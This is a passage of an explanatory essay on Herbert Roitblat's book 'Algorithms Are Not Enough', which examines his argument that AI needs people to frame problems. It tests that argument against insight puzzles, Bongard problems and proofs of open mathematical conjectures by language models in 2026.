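# Herbert Roitblat's "Algorithms Are Not Enough": the argument that current AI methods cannot reach general intelligence

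## The book and the two kinds of problem it distinguishes

*Algorithms Are Not Enough* (MIT Press, October 2020) is a book by Herbert Roitblat, a psychologist and data scientist, about why artificial intelligence has not yet become general. Roitblat uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine that can handle the full range of problems people solve, including finding and framing those problems. He argues that AI programs succeed on problems that people have already put into a form a computer can use, and that a general intelligence would have to put problems into that form itself. He does not think this is impossible for machines in principle, but he thinks that nobody yet knows how to build a machine that does it, and that making current machines larger will not be enough.

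Roitblat came to machine learning through research on dolphins. He took a doctorate in psychology at Berkeley and became a professor of psychology at the University of Hawaii, according to NACLE's *Lecturer Bios*, a directory of teachers in legal education. For more than 15 years he studied how dolphins recognise objects from the echoes of their own sounds. In *Natural Dolphin Echo Recognition Using an Integrator Gateway Network*, Roitblat, Moore and colleagues (1990) modelled this with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Their network pooled information from several echoes and classified targets with about 90% accuracy, compared with about 63% for a standard network. The improvement came from a design decision made by people, and thirty years later such decisions were central to Roitblat's argument.

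He later moved from studying echoes to studying words. He told IT World Canada that he had become interested in ambiguous words such as "strike", whose intended meaning a reader settles within about 200 milliseconds of meeting it in a sentence. He applied neural networks to the same task, co-founded the search company DolphinSearch, and later co-founded OrcaTec, which sold software for sorting documents in lawsuits. He and two co-authors published a study that compared computer classification of legal documents with manual review; OrcaTec (2010) announced it on its blog. By the time he published the book's criticism of machine learning, he had built and sold such systems for two decades and was principal data scientist at Mimecast, an email-security company.

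The book's twelve chapters begin with human intelligence and then cover the main approaches to AI: symbol manipulation, machine learning, neural networks and recent advances. Later chapters cover what Roitblat calls the building blocks of intelligence, then expertise and the history of algorithms. The last two dismiss fears of a "robopocalypse" and discuss general intelligence itself. In the abstract printed in library catalogues, Roitblat borrows an image from the Greek poet Archilochus, in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. He says AI researchers have been building hedgehogs, and that putting many hedgehogs together does not produce a fox.

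Roitblat argues that general intelligence involves more than algorithmic processes, though he grants that the human brain uses algorithms too. He also believes that AGI is possible. Everything a digital computer does is an algorithm in the computer scientist's broad sense, so these views are consistent only if "algorithm", in his argument and in the book's title, means something narrower, roughly a step-by-step procedure for a problem whose steps somebody has already laid out. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) still held that general intelligence "may be achievable", given inventions and discoveries that nobody has yet made. He also wrote there that he had no full theory of it, which is more modest than the "roadmap" of the catalogue abstract.

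### Path problems, ill-structured problems and insight problems

Roitblat's argument depends on a classification of problems because he measures generality by the types of problem a solver can handle, not by how many problems it can solve. A pocket calculator, he points out, can solve a nearly infinite number of problems, but nobody would call it a general intelligence.

A path problem is well structured. The solver receives a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves, and must find a route from the start to the goal. Chess is the usual example, since the opening position, the legal moves and the conditions for checkmate are all explicit. Cognitive psychologists call these "move problems", and Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, credit the formal definition to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built one of the field's first computational theories on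 it. The solver can usually estimate how far away the goal is. Most machine learning depends on such an estimate. A training program measures the model's current error and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it, so each adjustment counts as a move.

All of this presupposes a representation, a description of the problem that specifies what counts as a state, a move and a solution. The rules of chess supply most of that, but an ill-structured problem lacks a given set of moves, an agreed test for success, or both. Roitblat's large example is climate change, which could be treated as a problem of removing carbon from the air, emitting less, or limiting the damage, as Venice has done with flood barriers at the entrance to its lagoon. Choosing among these framings is much of the work, and no definitive test shows whether the chosen remedy worked. He concedes that problems of this size may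 be too much to ask of any model, but says that ordinary people deal with smaller ones of the same kind every day.

An insight problem becomes easy once the solver finds a different representation, but the solver sees little sign of progress before then. Roitblat retells the old story of Archimedes in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an article adapted from the book. Archimedes had to find out whether a goldsmith had mixed silver into a king's crown. Silver is less dense than gold, so the crown's weight and volume would settle the question, but its shape was too irregular for anyone to measure its volume with a ruler. Archimedes noticed at the baths that a body sinking into water displaces its own volume, which gave him a simple way to measure the crown. The psychologist Norman Maier studied another insight problem in the laboratory in 1931. The task was to tie together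 two strings that hung from a ceiling too far apart for one person to hold both. The solver had to see a screwdriver as a weight rather than a tool for turning screws, tie it to one string, and set the string swinging.

Ill-structured problems and insight problems overlap, since both require a representation that nobody has supplied, and publicity for the book tends to treat them as one kind. The difference matters for testing machines, because insight problems such as the crown and the strings have definite answers that anyone can check, whereas an ill-structured problem such as climate policy does not.

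### Socks in a drawer

A drawer holds black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four. How many must a person take out to be certain of a matching pair?

The answer is three. Two socks may differ in colour, but a third must then match one of them, whatever the ratio and whether or not the draw is random. Roitblat reports that many educated people treat this as a question about sampling and try to reason from the ratio. If the drawer is large, the ratio does give the probability that two socks drawn at random match, which is (5/9)² + (4/9)² = 41/81, or slightly more than half. But the problem is to find how many socks guarantee a pair, and no such probability settles that.

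The ratio distracts the solver and leads them to the wrong representation. With the right one, the problem can be solved by checking four cases, which a very simple program could do. Any difficulty lies in seeing that the question is about which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

### The mutilated checkerboard

The second example has a longer history in logic and computer science. A checkerboard has 64 squares, 32 black and 32 red, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares, will cover it. Someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners, both red. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

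A covering seems possible, since 31 dominoes cover exactly 62 squares. A program can search for one by laying a domino on the first free square, going on to the next, and backing up whenever it leaves a square that no domino can cover. Roitblat notes that a full board has more than 12 million arrangements, too many for a person to try but feasible for a computer. Progress is also hard to judge, because it is easy to lay 30 dominoes and have two squares left over, which looks like one domino short of success.

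Those two leftover squares are always black, and the reason also solves the problem. Neighbouring squares on a checkerboard differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one red, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. The damaged board has 32 black squares and 30 red, which proves that no arrangement can work without having to try any. Mathematicians call this a colouring argument and use it on many tiling problems.

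The colouring argument also works at every size. On a board with an even number *n* of squares along each side, removing two opposite corners leaves *n*²/2 squares of one colour and *n*²/2 − 2 of the other, while the dominoes would need *n*²/2 − 1 of each. Exhaustive search has to start again for each new board, and the work grows quickly. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) cites a result that any proof of impossibility in resolution, a standard system of step-by-step logical deduction, must be of exponential size. The same paper describes a solver that falls between these two approaches. It works through the board column by column, and this order greatly improves its performance even though the program never recasts the puzzle in terms of colour. Roitblat could fairly reply that people came up with the column order.

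### How firm the distinction is

The checkerboard also shows a weakness in the classification. In the adapted article, Roitblat writes that the solver of an insight problem receives no starting state, goal or set of moves, but the checkerboard puzzle provides all three. Batchelder and Alexander put it first among eighteen classic brainteasers and class it as one of only two that are strictly move problems. Their account of insight problems is looser than Roitblat's. They find no agreed definition and instead list eight common features, including that the likely first representation fails, that a better one leads quickly to the answer, and that the answer uses only what the solver already knew. The checkerboard fits these features well enough, even though it is also a move problem.

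So it seems better to distinguish ways of approaching a puzzle than puzzles themselves. One solver can treat the checkerboard as a path problem and search through the layouts, while another can look for a different description. Roitblat allows for this when he says that brute force may solve particular instances of an insight problem. His claim has to be that AI programs cannot find the new representation, and listing which puzzles they can solve does not show whether that is true.

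A more serious doubt is whether finding a representation differs in kind from search. In 1990 Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied people working on this puzzle and argued that solvers use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to narrow the search. *What makes an insight problem?* singles out their work as an exception to the general failure of information-processing theories to explain insight. Roitblat himself quotes their comparison with a person hunting for a diamond in a dark room, who may give up groping for the stone and look for the light switch. That person is still searching, and if Kaplan and Simon are right, insight is likewise a search through possible descriptions of a problem. Path and insight problems may then differ only in degree. Roitblat answers that an AI model can grope for the diamond or look for the switch, but cannot change from one to the other unless its designers built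 in both.

Psychologists cannot currently settle this. Batchelder and Alexander conclude that very little is known about how people solve such puzzles, drawing partly on a problem-solving course in which more than 2,000 students had struggled with them, and Roitblat agrees. This helps his argument because engineers have no account of human insight to copy, but it also makes it harder to say what a machine would be missing.

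### Reception

Few reviews of the book can be found. The fullest is *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems* by the technology writer Ben Dickson, which appeared on TechTalks in March 2021 and was republished by VentureBeat. Dickson accepts the thesis and raises few objections. He mostly explains it, going through the branches of AI and finding that in each one people had to supply the representation. The review is more useful for Roitblat's replies to Dickson's emails, in which he attributes the flaws of AI to its creators "rather than inherent properties of computational decision making" and expects them to diminish with time. In the legal-technology trade, where he had made his name, Roitblat discussed the book on EDRM's podcast in *John, Tom and Dr. J discuss AI with Herb Roitblat*.

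Mind Matters' *Great Ideas Can Come From the “Quirks” of Human Intelligence* (2021) draws on the adapted article but focuses on people's departures from strict logic, the "quirks" of the title. Roitblat describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between two treatments for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first treatment was described as saving 200 lives, 72% chose it; when it was described as letting 400 people die, which is the same outcome, 22% did. Roitblat suggests that such lapses come from the same mental processes as good decisions, and that jumping to conclusions may help people learn from very few examples. He expects computers to lag in creativity and common sense "for some time".

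The body of the Mind Matters article stays close to that, saying only that insight might not be easy to automate. Its subtitle makthe stronger claim that AI lacks the quirks and so does not generate the great ideas. The page ends with an appeal for donations that contains the phrase "enduring truth of human exceptionalism", a claim Roitblat does not make. In *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), he wrote that understanding is "potentially within the capabilities of machines" and proposed a research programme to achieve it.

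## The argument that people formulate the problem and machines only search

Roitblat supports his thesis by examining AI methods one by one and asking which part of the work people did. In each case, he concludes that people decide how to describe the problem, and the machine then searches the possibilities that description allows.

### What the designer fixes and what the machine finds

Symbolic AI, which dominated the field's early decades, works with facts and rules that the designer writes down. The program then searches for a path to the goal. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible states, as Hélie and Pizlo note in *When is psychology research useful in artificial intelligence*. That is too many to search in full, so programmers also have to supply rules of thumb about which moves deserve attention. Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require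 general intelligence. Programmers instead built winning programs by reducing chess to a tree of moves and countermoves.

This works only where people can state the rules, and nobody can write down the rules by which a child recognises a face. In a passage that TechTalks quotes from the book, Roitblat writes that chess and calculus are easy for a computer compared with what a one-year-old child or a rat can do.

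Supervised machine learning replaces the rules with examples. Roitblat describes it as representing a problem by three sets of numbers: the inputs, the outputs, and the parameters of the model that connects them. Take a program that predicts rain from humidity *h* and temperature *t*. A simple model gives the probability of rain as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*h* + *w*₂*t* + *b*)))

The inputs are *h* and *t*, the output is *p*, and the parameters are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*. Training compares *p* with the weather records, where *y* is 1 for a day with rain and 0 for a dry one, and adds up the squared errors, *E* = Σ(*p* − *y*)². It then repeatedly changes each parameter slightly to make *E* smaller. The machine finds only the values of these three parameters. A person chose to predict rain, judged humidity and temperature to be the relevant evidence, and decided that a weighted sum would capture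 their effect. If rain in that town depends mostly on the direction of the wind, training on these inputs will not reveal it.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos summarized this in his 2012 article *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* with the formula learning = representation + evaluation + optimization. In the rain example, the representation is the family of functions the equation can express as its parameters vary, the evaluation is the squared error, and the optimization is the rule for changing the parameters. Domingos pointed out that a program cannot learn a function outside the family its representation allows. Roitblat gave TechTalks almost the same three-part description by email, and added that nobody has a method for generating the three parts.

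Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and training may adjust millions of parameters or more. Engineers still choose the number and type of layers, the measure of error and the size of each adjustment. Unsupervised learning needs no labelled examples, but a person has to pick a goal, such as spotting unusual traffic on a computer network. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, receives rewards or penalties, and finds a way of acting that earns more reward. The designer supplies the environment, the possible actions and the rewards, and often simplifies the problem too. When OpenAI built a system to play the video game Dota 2, its engineers reduced the number of playable characters.

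Roitblat's description of AI seems right for 2020, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a similar one. He writes that every successful application of machine learning is "hard won" by engineers who analyse the problem, choose the algorithms and design their connection to the data.

Engineers chose the representation in past systems, but that does not show that a machine couldn't choose one. By 2020 engineers had written programs that search among network architectures and keep the best. Roitblat's reply to other proposed improvements, such as combining neural networks with symbolic AI, would also apply to these programs, because they still search a space that somebody structured beforehand. But this is true of any program, because somebody wrote it. Unless he says how much prior structure is too much, no machine could ever be a counterexample.

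### Whether deep networks learn their own representations

Roitblat argues that deep learning still relies on people to formulate the problem, because the designer chooses the network's structure and that structure determines which representations the network can derive. Many researchers would say that deep learning is an exception because a deep network learns for itself which features of its input matter, but Roitblat calls this description incorrect.

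A very small network is enough to test this. Suppose it must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ cannot do this. Firing for (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires *w*₁ > θ and *w*₂ > θ, and not firing for (0, 0) requires θ ≥ 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires for (1, 1), where it should output 0.

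If the designer adds two more units between the inputs and the output, one can learn to detect that at least one input is on, and the other that both are. The output unit then fires when the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Training can find this solution or an equivalent one without the designer specifying what either added unit should detect.

Roitblat's premise is true, but his conclusion does not follow from it. A network's structure limits which representations it can form, but does not select one of them. For large networks, the limit is fairly loose. Mathematicians proved in the late 1980s that a network with a single layer of intermediate units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy, if the layer is big enough. Brain anatomy also limits what people can represent, and few would conclude that people do not form their own concepts.

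His denial is more plausible if "representation" means the description of the problem, as his larger argument requires. The small network learned a useful description of its inputs, but it did not determine that these four cases made up a problem or what would count as solving it. By "representation", advocates of deep learning usually mean a description of the inputs and Roitblat a description of the problem, although his wording covers both.

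### Bongard problems

A set of visual puzzles gives some idea of how much difference it makes when people take over the second kind of work. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, designed 100 of them in the 1960s. Each puzzle shows six drawings on the left that follow one rule and six on the right that follow another, usually its opposite, and the solver has to say what the rules are. In an easy example from Kharagorgiev (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning*, the left side shows triangles and the right side quadrilaterals. Harder puzzles depend on features with no ready-made name, such as whether the narrow "neck" of a shape runs horizontally or vertically. According to *Evaluation of Deep Learning on an Abstract Image Classification Dataset* (2017), Bongard thought that neural networks would never solve these problems, but by a solution he meant a written description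 of the difference.

Kharagorgiev gave his network an easier task. It received some drawings from each side, labelled left or right, and had to sort the rest. Each drawing had only two possible answers, and a network could choose correctly without having anything that corresponds to a statement of the rule. This clearly fits Roitblat's description, since a person turned an open question into a classification problem and left the classification to the machine.

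Vision-language models, which accept pictures and answer in words, can attempt the original task. Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) gave all 100 puzzles to several of them in *Bongard in Wonderland*. The best, OpenAI's o1, stated the rules correctly for 43. It solved 57 when it could choose from a list of all 100 pairs of rules, and 91 when the list had only ten pairs. The puzzles are not easy for people either. Of 20 people who tried 99 of them, the best solved 68 and the average was about 47.

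In another test, they asked o1 to propose several possible rules for each puzzle without choosing one, and the correct rule was among its suggestions for 72 of the 100. So o1 could often produce the right rule but failed to pick it out. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) built a system to address this problem. A language model suggests twelve rules, and the system tests each one against the drawings, partly by writing short programs that try to sort the drawings. This raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44 to 51 of 99, a little above the human average. The puzzles have been in print for decades, so a model may have memorized some answers. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides in a sorting task, which hardly changed the accuracy, but the model was given the rule both times and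 so had little need for memory.

Newly made puzzles avoid that difficulty, and on these the results favour Roitblat. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol on computer-generated puzzles of Bongard's type. The model picked the right rule from a list 69% of the time but stated it unaided only 21% of the time. On puzzles that combined two conditions, it picked the right rule 84% of the time and stated it 5% of the time. When given a rule in words, it could usually write a program that drew correct examples, so its weakness was in finding the rule. A small language model marked the answers (it agreed with human markers 94% of the time) and the study gives no human scores for comparison, so these figures need some caution. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) found a similar pattern with realistic pictures and older open-weight models. The best model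 chose correctly between two rules 91% of the time and among sixteen 57% of the time, but all the models did poorly when they had to put the rule into words.

Results on related puzzles have been different. In ARC-AGI-2 a solver is given a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how one grid turns into the other, and applies the rule to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3 the solver plays small games without instructions and has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored below 1% on these games earlier in 2026, often because they identified what an action had changed but not the general rule. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The perfect score came from a test set-up that people had adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard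 set-up the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Even 70% is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Roitblat's claim. A model that works out the unstated goal of an unfamiliar game does something he assigns to the designer. He could correctly answer that people built each game with a goal for the player to find. But people also built the answers into Bongard problems and the checkerboard problem.

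### Simon's opposing account

The strongest case against Roitblat comes from Herbert Simon. Roitblat takes his definition of a well-structured problem from Simon's 1973 paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, but Simon wrote that paper to argue that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and that the same mechanisms can deal with both.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The problem is ill structured at first, but the architect works on only part of it at a time. A few general requirements bring to mind the usual parts of a house, and each part raises smaller questions. A question such as how to heat a room of a certain size is well structured. As the work goes on, the architect remembers further constraints or hears of them from the client, and the problem changes. Simon called such a problem well structured in the small but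 ill structured in the large. He also argued that chess, which seems well structured, is ill structured in practice, because no player can search the full tree of moves and players therefore have to make up intermediate goals and revise them during the game.

If Simon is right, formulating a problem is the same kind of activity as solving it, with memory supplying new pieces along the way. But his account depends heavily on that memory. The architect already knows what houses consist of, and Simon sketched a system that would retrieve such knowledge but did not build one that could design a house. Roitblat can accept Simon's whole description and still ask where a machine would get the knowledge if people did not put it there.

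Kaplan and Simon's 1990 study, *In Search of Insight*, compared four logically equivalent versions of a checkerboard puzzle. One board was blank, one had the usual two colours, and two had alternating words printed on the squares, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People solved the bread-and-butter version fastest and the blank version slowest. The words have no obvious place in a puzzle about dominoes, so they draw attention to the fact that neighbouring squares always form a pair of opposites.

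Kaplan and Simon argue that solvers need such clues because a problem can be described in an enormous number of ways. Solvers can also get clues from their failures. Someone who keeps ending up with two uncovered squares may notice that they always have the same colour. A programmer could write down the heuristic of looking for what stays constant across failed attempts. In a 1995 lecture, *Explaining the Ineffable*, Simon similarly described intuition as the recognition of patterns familiar from experience.

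Changing the representation need not involve a flash of insight. Hélie and Pizlo discuss the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 13 cities there are more than 200 million tours, yet people draw a nearly optimal one in under half a minute. On one hypothesis, they group nearby cities into clusters, order the clusters, and only then choose the route inside each. This would be a methodical way to replace the original problem with an easier one.

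This removes the main reason for thinking that insight is a different kind of process from search, though it doesn't show that the machines of 2020 could find new representations. The remaining question is whether a machine can acquire enough descriptions and good enough ways of choosing among them. The system of Langenfeld and colleagues already does a little of this by proposing descriptions and keeping those that pass a test, although people designed that division of labour.

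### What the title can mean

Roitblat cannot mean "algorithm" in the computer scientist's broad sense, because the book's title would then rule out the machine he thinks possible. In the article adapted from the book, he writes that an algorithm or other step-by-step procedure usually fails on insight problems, and is very tedious where it does work. He thus concedes that such a procedure may solve some of them. Exhaustive search does solve the checkerboard puzzle for any given board, so he can object only that it is slow and narrow. He also cannot mean a procedure that guarantees the right answer, as opposed to a rule of thumb, because he describes machine learning as full of rules of thumb.

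The best reading of Roitblat's claim is that procedures which work inside a representation are not enough without some process that produces the representation. That process could itself be an algorithm in the computer scientist's sense, so Roitblat is not making the argument of the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human understanding involves something no computer could compute. Roitblat is pointing to a missing process, though his title makes this sound more like a limit on computation than it is.

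### What Roitblat thinks is missing

Roitblat argues that current AI lacks the ability to notice, define and represent a problem, and to recognize what knowledge is missing and acquire it. He lists perception, analogy, ambiguity, common sense and creativity among the building blocks of general intelligence. He describes what a general intelligence would do but leaves open how to build one.

He came closer to a design in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), which starts from John Locke's view that words are signs for ideas. Roitblat proposes that a machine would understand a sentence if it connected the sentence to concepts that are separate from the statistics of language and work like small theories. A theory goes beyond the observations behind it, makes predictions, and may turn out wrong. His example is a child who gets cotton candy on a visit to the zoo and then expects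 it on every visit.

Roitblat wants these concepts to be real parts of the machine, and he explains this with a distinction from 1940s psychology. Electrical resistance, the ratio of voltage to current, only summarises measurements, whereas electrons exist apart from the measurements and can explain them. Similarly, saying that a program "reasons" because it passes reasoning tests only restates the test results. The concepts he has in mind would exist apart from those results, as electrons do, and could explain them.

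He suggests properties for researchers to look into. The concepts should represent objects that persist, causes and effects, and what follows from what, and they should allow two things to be similar in one context and different in another. He warns against turning the list into a test, since a machine might meet every item without understanding anything. He says that how such concepts are constructed "has yet to be investigated". The essay gives even less attention to goals. It is about what words mean to a machine, and it does not propose how a machine would come to set itself a problem.

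Roitblat's view of how new ideas arise is closer to Simon's than the rest of the book suggests. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who tried combination after combination for fifteen days before the right ones came together during a sleepless night. Roitblat observes that trying every pair of concepts would take too long even for a very large computer, so unless Poincaré was remarkably lucky, he must have had some unknown method of selecting the promising ones. Kaplan and Simon had said much the same about the checkerboard problem and called the process search.

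## Language models and problems that nobody had solved

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI released GPT-3, for a time the best known of these models, in the year Roitblat's book came out. Roitblat thought his argument applied to them too. He told TechTalks in 2021 that they were "plagiarists with a layer of abstraction" and that their output had the statistical properties of their training text but no relation to anything outside language.

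By 2023 some senior researchers thought that AI had already reached general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued this in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, mainly on the grounds that language models "perform a wide variety of tasks without being explicitly trained on each one". A commentary in *Nature* reached the same conclusion in early 2026. It required both breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers design language models to give the outward signs of intelligence, so judging them by those signs is circular. He is less concerned about tasks where only the function matters, such as writing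 computer code, because the code can be judged by whether it runs.

Part of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. Roitblat's definition includes finding and framing problems, and a system could have a good deal of breadth and depth without doing either. But he also disagreed about what the models were doing.

### One task or many

Roitblat replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in *Language Models Not Artificial General Intelligence*. He wrote that the varied tasks they described are all variants of one task, predicting the next word from the previous ones. In his view, a model that seems to translate, summarise or do sums is only continuing a text, and the "multiple" tasks are the observer's interpretation. He appealed to Occam's razor, arguing that if the conditional probabilities of words are enough to explain the output, nobody needs to suppose a cognitive process as well.

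The probabilities in question multiply together. For a text of *n* words,

P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

This is an identity of probability theory, and it holds for every possible distribution over texts, including the one that describes what a very good mathematician would write. So producing one word at a time does not prevent a model from having any ability that can be shown in writing, just as typing one key at a time does not prevent a person from having it. Occam's razor adds little support to the argument, because something has to compute the probabilities, and counting past phrases is not enough to do that for a text unlike any in the training data.

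Roitblat also makes a testable claim in his reply, that a model gives the right response when its training text included the same problem or a similar one. If so, the model should fail on problems whose solution nobody has written down.

### The prediction of February 2025

In his 2025 paper, Roitblat predicted that language models would not be able to solve "insight problems for which there is no known answer". He wrote that they can report the solutions to famous insight problems because those solutions are all over the web. He also granted that a model given every published paper on tiling could probably pick out the colouring argument for the mutilated checkerboard.

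His reason was how the work is divided between people and the machine. The paper lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model's success, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the choice of problems and the prompt. It lists only one contribution by the machine, which adjusts parameters by gradient descent, the gradual reduction of error described earlier for the rain example. Roitblat calls the human contribution "anthropogenic debt".

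Gradient descent trains the model, and in ordinary use it has finished before anyone poses the problem. Neither column of the list includes what the trained model then does, which by 2026 could mean hours of work on a single question. Roitblat would probably credit this work to the training data or the prompt. He cites a study of medical diagnosis in which the researchers had spent a long time refining the model's prompt, and he concludes that the prompt writer supplied the intelligence. That explanation is reasonable when the prompt writer knows what a good answer looks like, but it is much weaker when nobody knows the answer.

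### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the papers fall into 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model solved 63% of these 372 problems in full and another 27% in special cases. There is a complete proof for 42% of the problems in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

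So the model made some progress on about 9% of the problems it was given. That rate matters for judging how capable the model is, but a single solved problem is enough to refute a prediction that models cannot solve such problems.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The title is deliberately ironic, since "stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models that dates, like Roitblat's "plagiarists", from 2021.

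Some results contradicted what experts believed, which counts against the idea that the models paraphrase their reading. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^ω steps by the best possible method, and finding ω had been a central problem since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω = 2. OpenAI's model proved that ω is 9/4, whereas plagiarizing the literature, with or without a layer of abstraction, would have been more likely to produce the answer 2.

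Roitblat's prediction failed. He was writing about the models of early 2025, but the reasons he gave apply to any model trained on text, and the paper's abstract extends its conclusions to "foreseeable" models. OpenAI has published little about how its model works, so the newer systems may contain some invention he had not seen. If so, an advance of the sort he called very difficult to predict arrived within 20 months.

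It is less clear whether these were insight problems in his sense, or only long ones. That requires looking at a proof.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know when a quantum computer can beat an ordinary one by a huge margin. They measured work by the number of times a machine has to read its input, a string of zeros and ones. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, compares the input to a row of closed boxes. An ordinary computer opens one box at a time. A quantum computer can interact with many boxes at once, which can reveal a pattern such as a repetition, though not everything in the boxes. The quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers depends on such a pattern. Aaronson and Ambainis asked about random strings, which almost never have one.

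A 1998 result turns this into a question about algebra. If a quantum computer reads its input *T* times, the probability that it outputs yes is a polynomial *p* in the bits of the input. The polynomial's degree *d* is at most 2*T*, and its value is always between 0 and 1. An ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one if it can estimate *p* after reading only a few bits.

Some bits matter more than others. The influence of bit *i* is the average, over all inputs *x*, of

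(*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* with bit *i* flipped))²

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example *p* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃. Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₃ always changes it by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes it by 0.2 when *x*₂ is 1 and not at all otherwise, so the squared change averages 0.02, and *x*₂ has the same influence. The conjecture is that whenever *p* varies appreciably, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of *p*. This bound does not depend on the number of bits.

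If that is true, the ordinary computer can use a simple strategy, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. The computer reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats. When no influential bit remains, the conjecture implies that the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can estimate what the quantum machine would answer. The influences of all the bits add up to at most *d*, and reading a bit lowers that total, on average, by the bit's own influence. If every bit the computer reads has influence of at least *τ*, the average number of reads is at most *d*/*τ*, which grows like a power of *T* and not exponentially.

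People tried to prove the conjecture for more than a decade. Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* records that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof in 2019 and retracted it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw. In August 2026, four researchers proved the quantum consequence for a restricted class of algorithms. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) then ran its research system, built on an unreleased Anthropic model, and on the third day had a complete proof that Lean accepted.

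People made the largest change in how the problem was represented, from quantum machines to polynomials. They also developed some of the tools. PSI credits ideas from Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, who had studied "fractional certificates", and from David Reimer, who had proved a well-known conjecture in probability. A certificate is a set of bits that settles a function's value, and a fractional certificate is a relaxed version of one.

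But nobody had seen how to get from these tools to the conjecture. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) outlines a proof that replaces a problem about the influence of bits with one about fractional certificates, then with an inequality over pairs of inputs, then with a lemma about routing, and finally with a problem about the determinants of two matrices. Each problem looks quite different from the one before. The same four experts told PSI that the proof extends several lines of earlier work and that everything comes together "in a rather magical way".

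The proof's familiar ingredients should not disqualify it. The colouring argument also uses only what a solver already knew, and psychologists list that as a typical feature of insight. It is reasonable to conclude that the system found a new way to describe the problem by combining old ones, after people had put the problem into a form where this could work.

The October papers contain a clearer case of an invented representation. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns which optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Proofs in this area use a code, which is a way of writing down a proposed solution so that checking a few random places will expose a bad one. A code is therefore literally a representation. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote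 that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the two that specialists normally use, and called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper horribly written, but Lean accepted the proof.

### Is proof a path problem?

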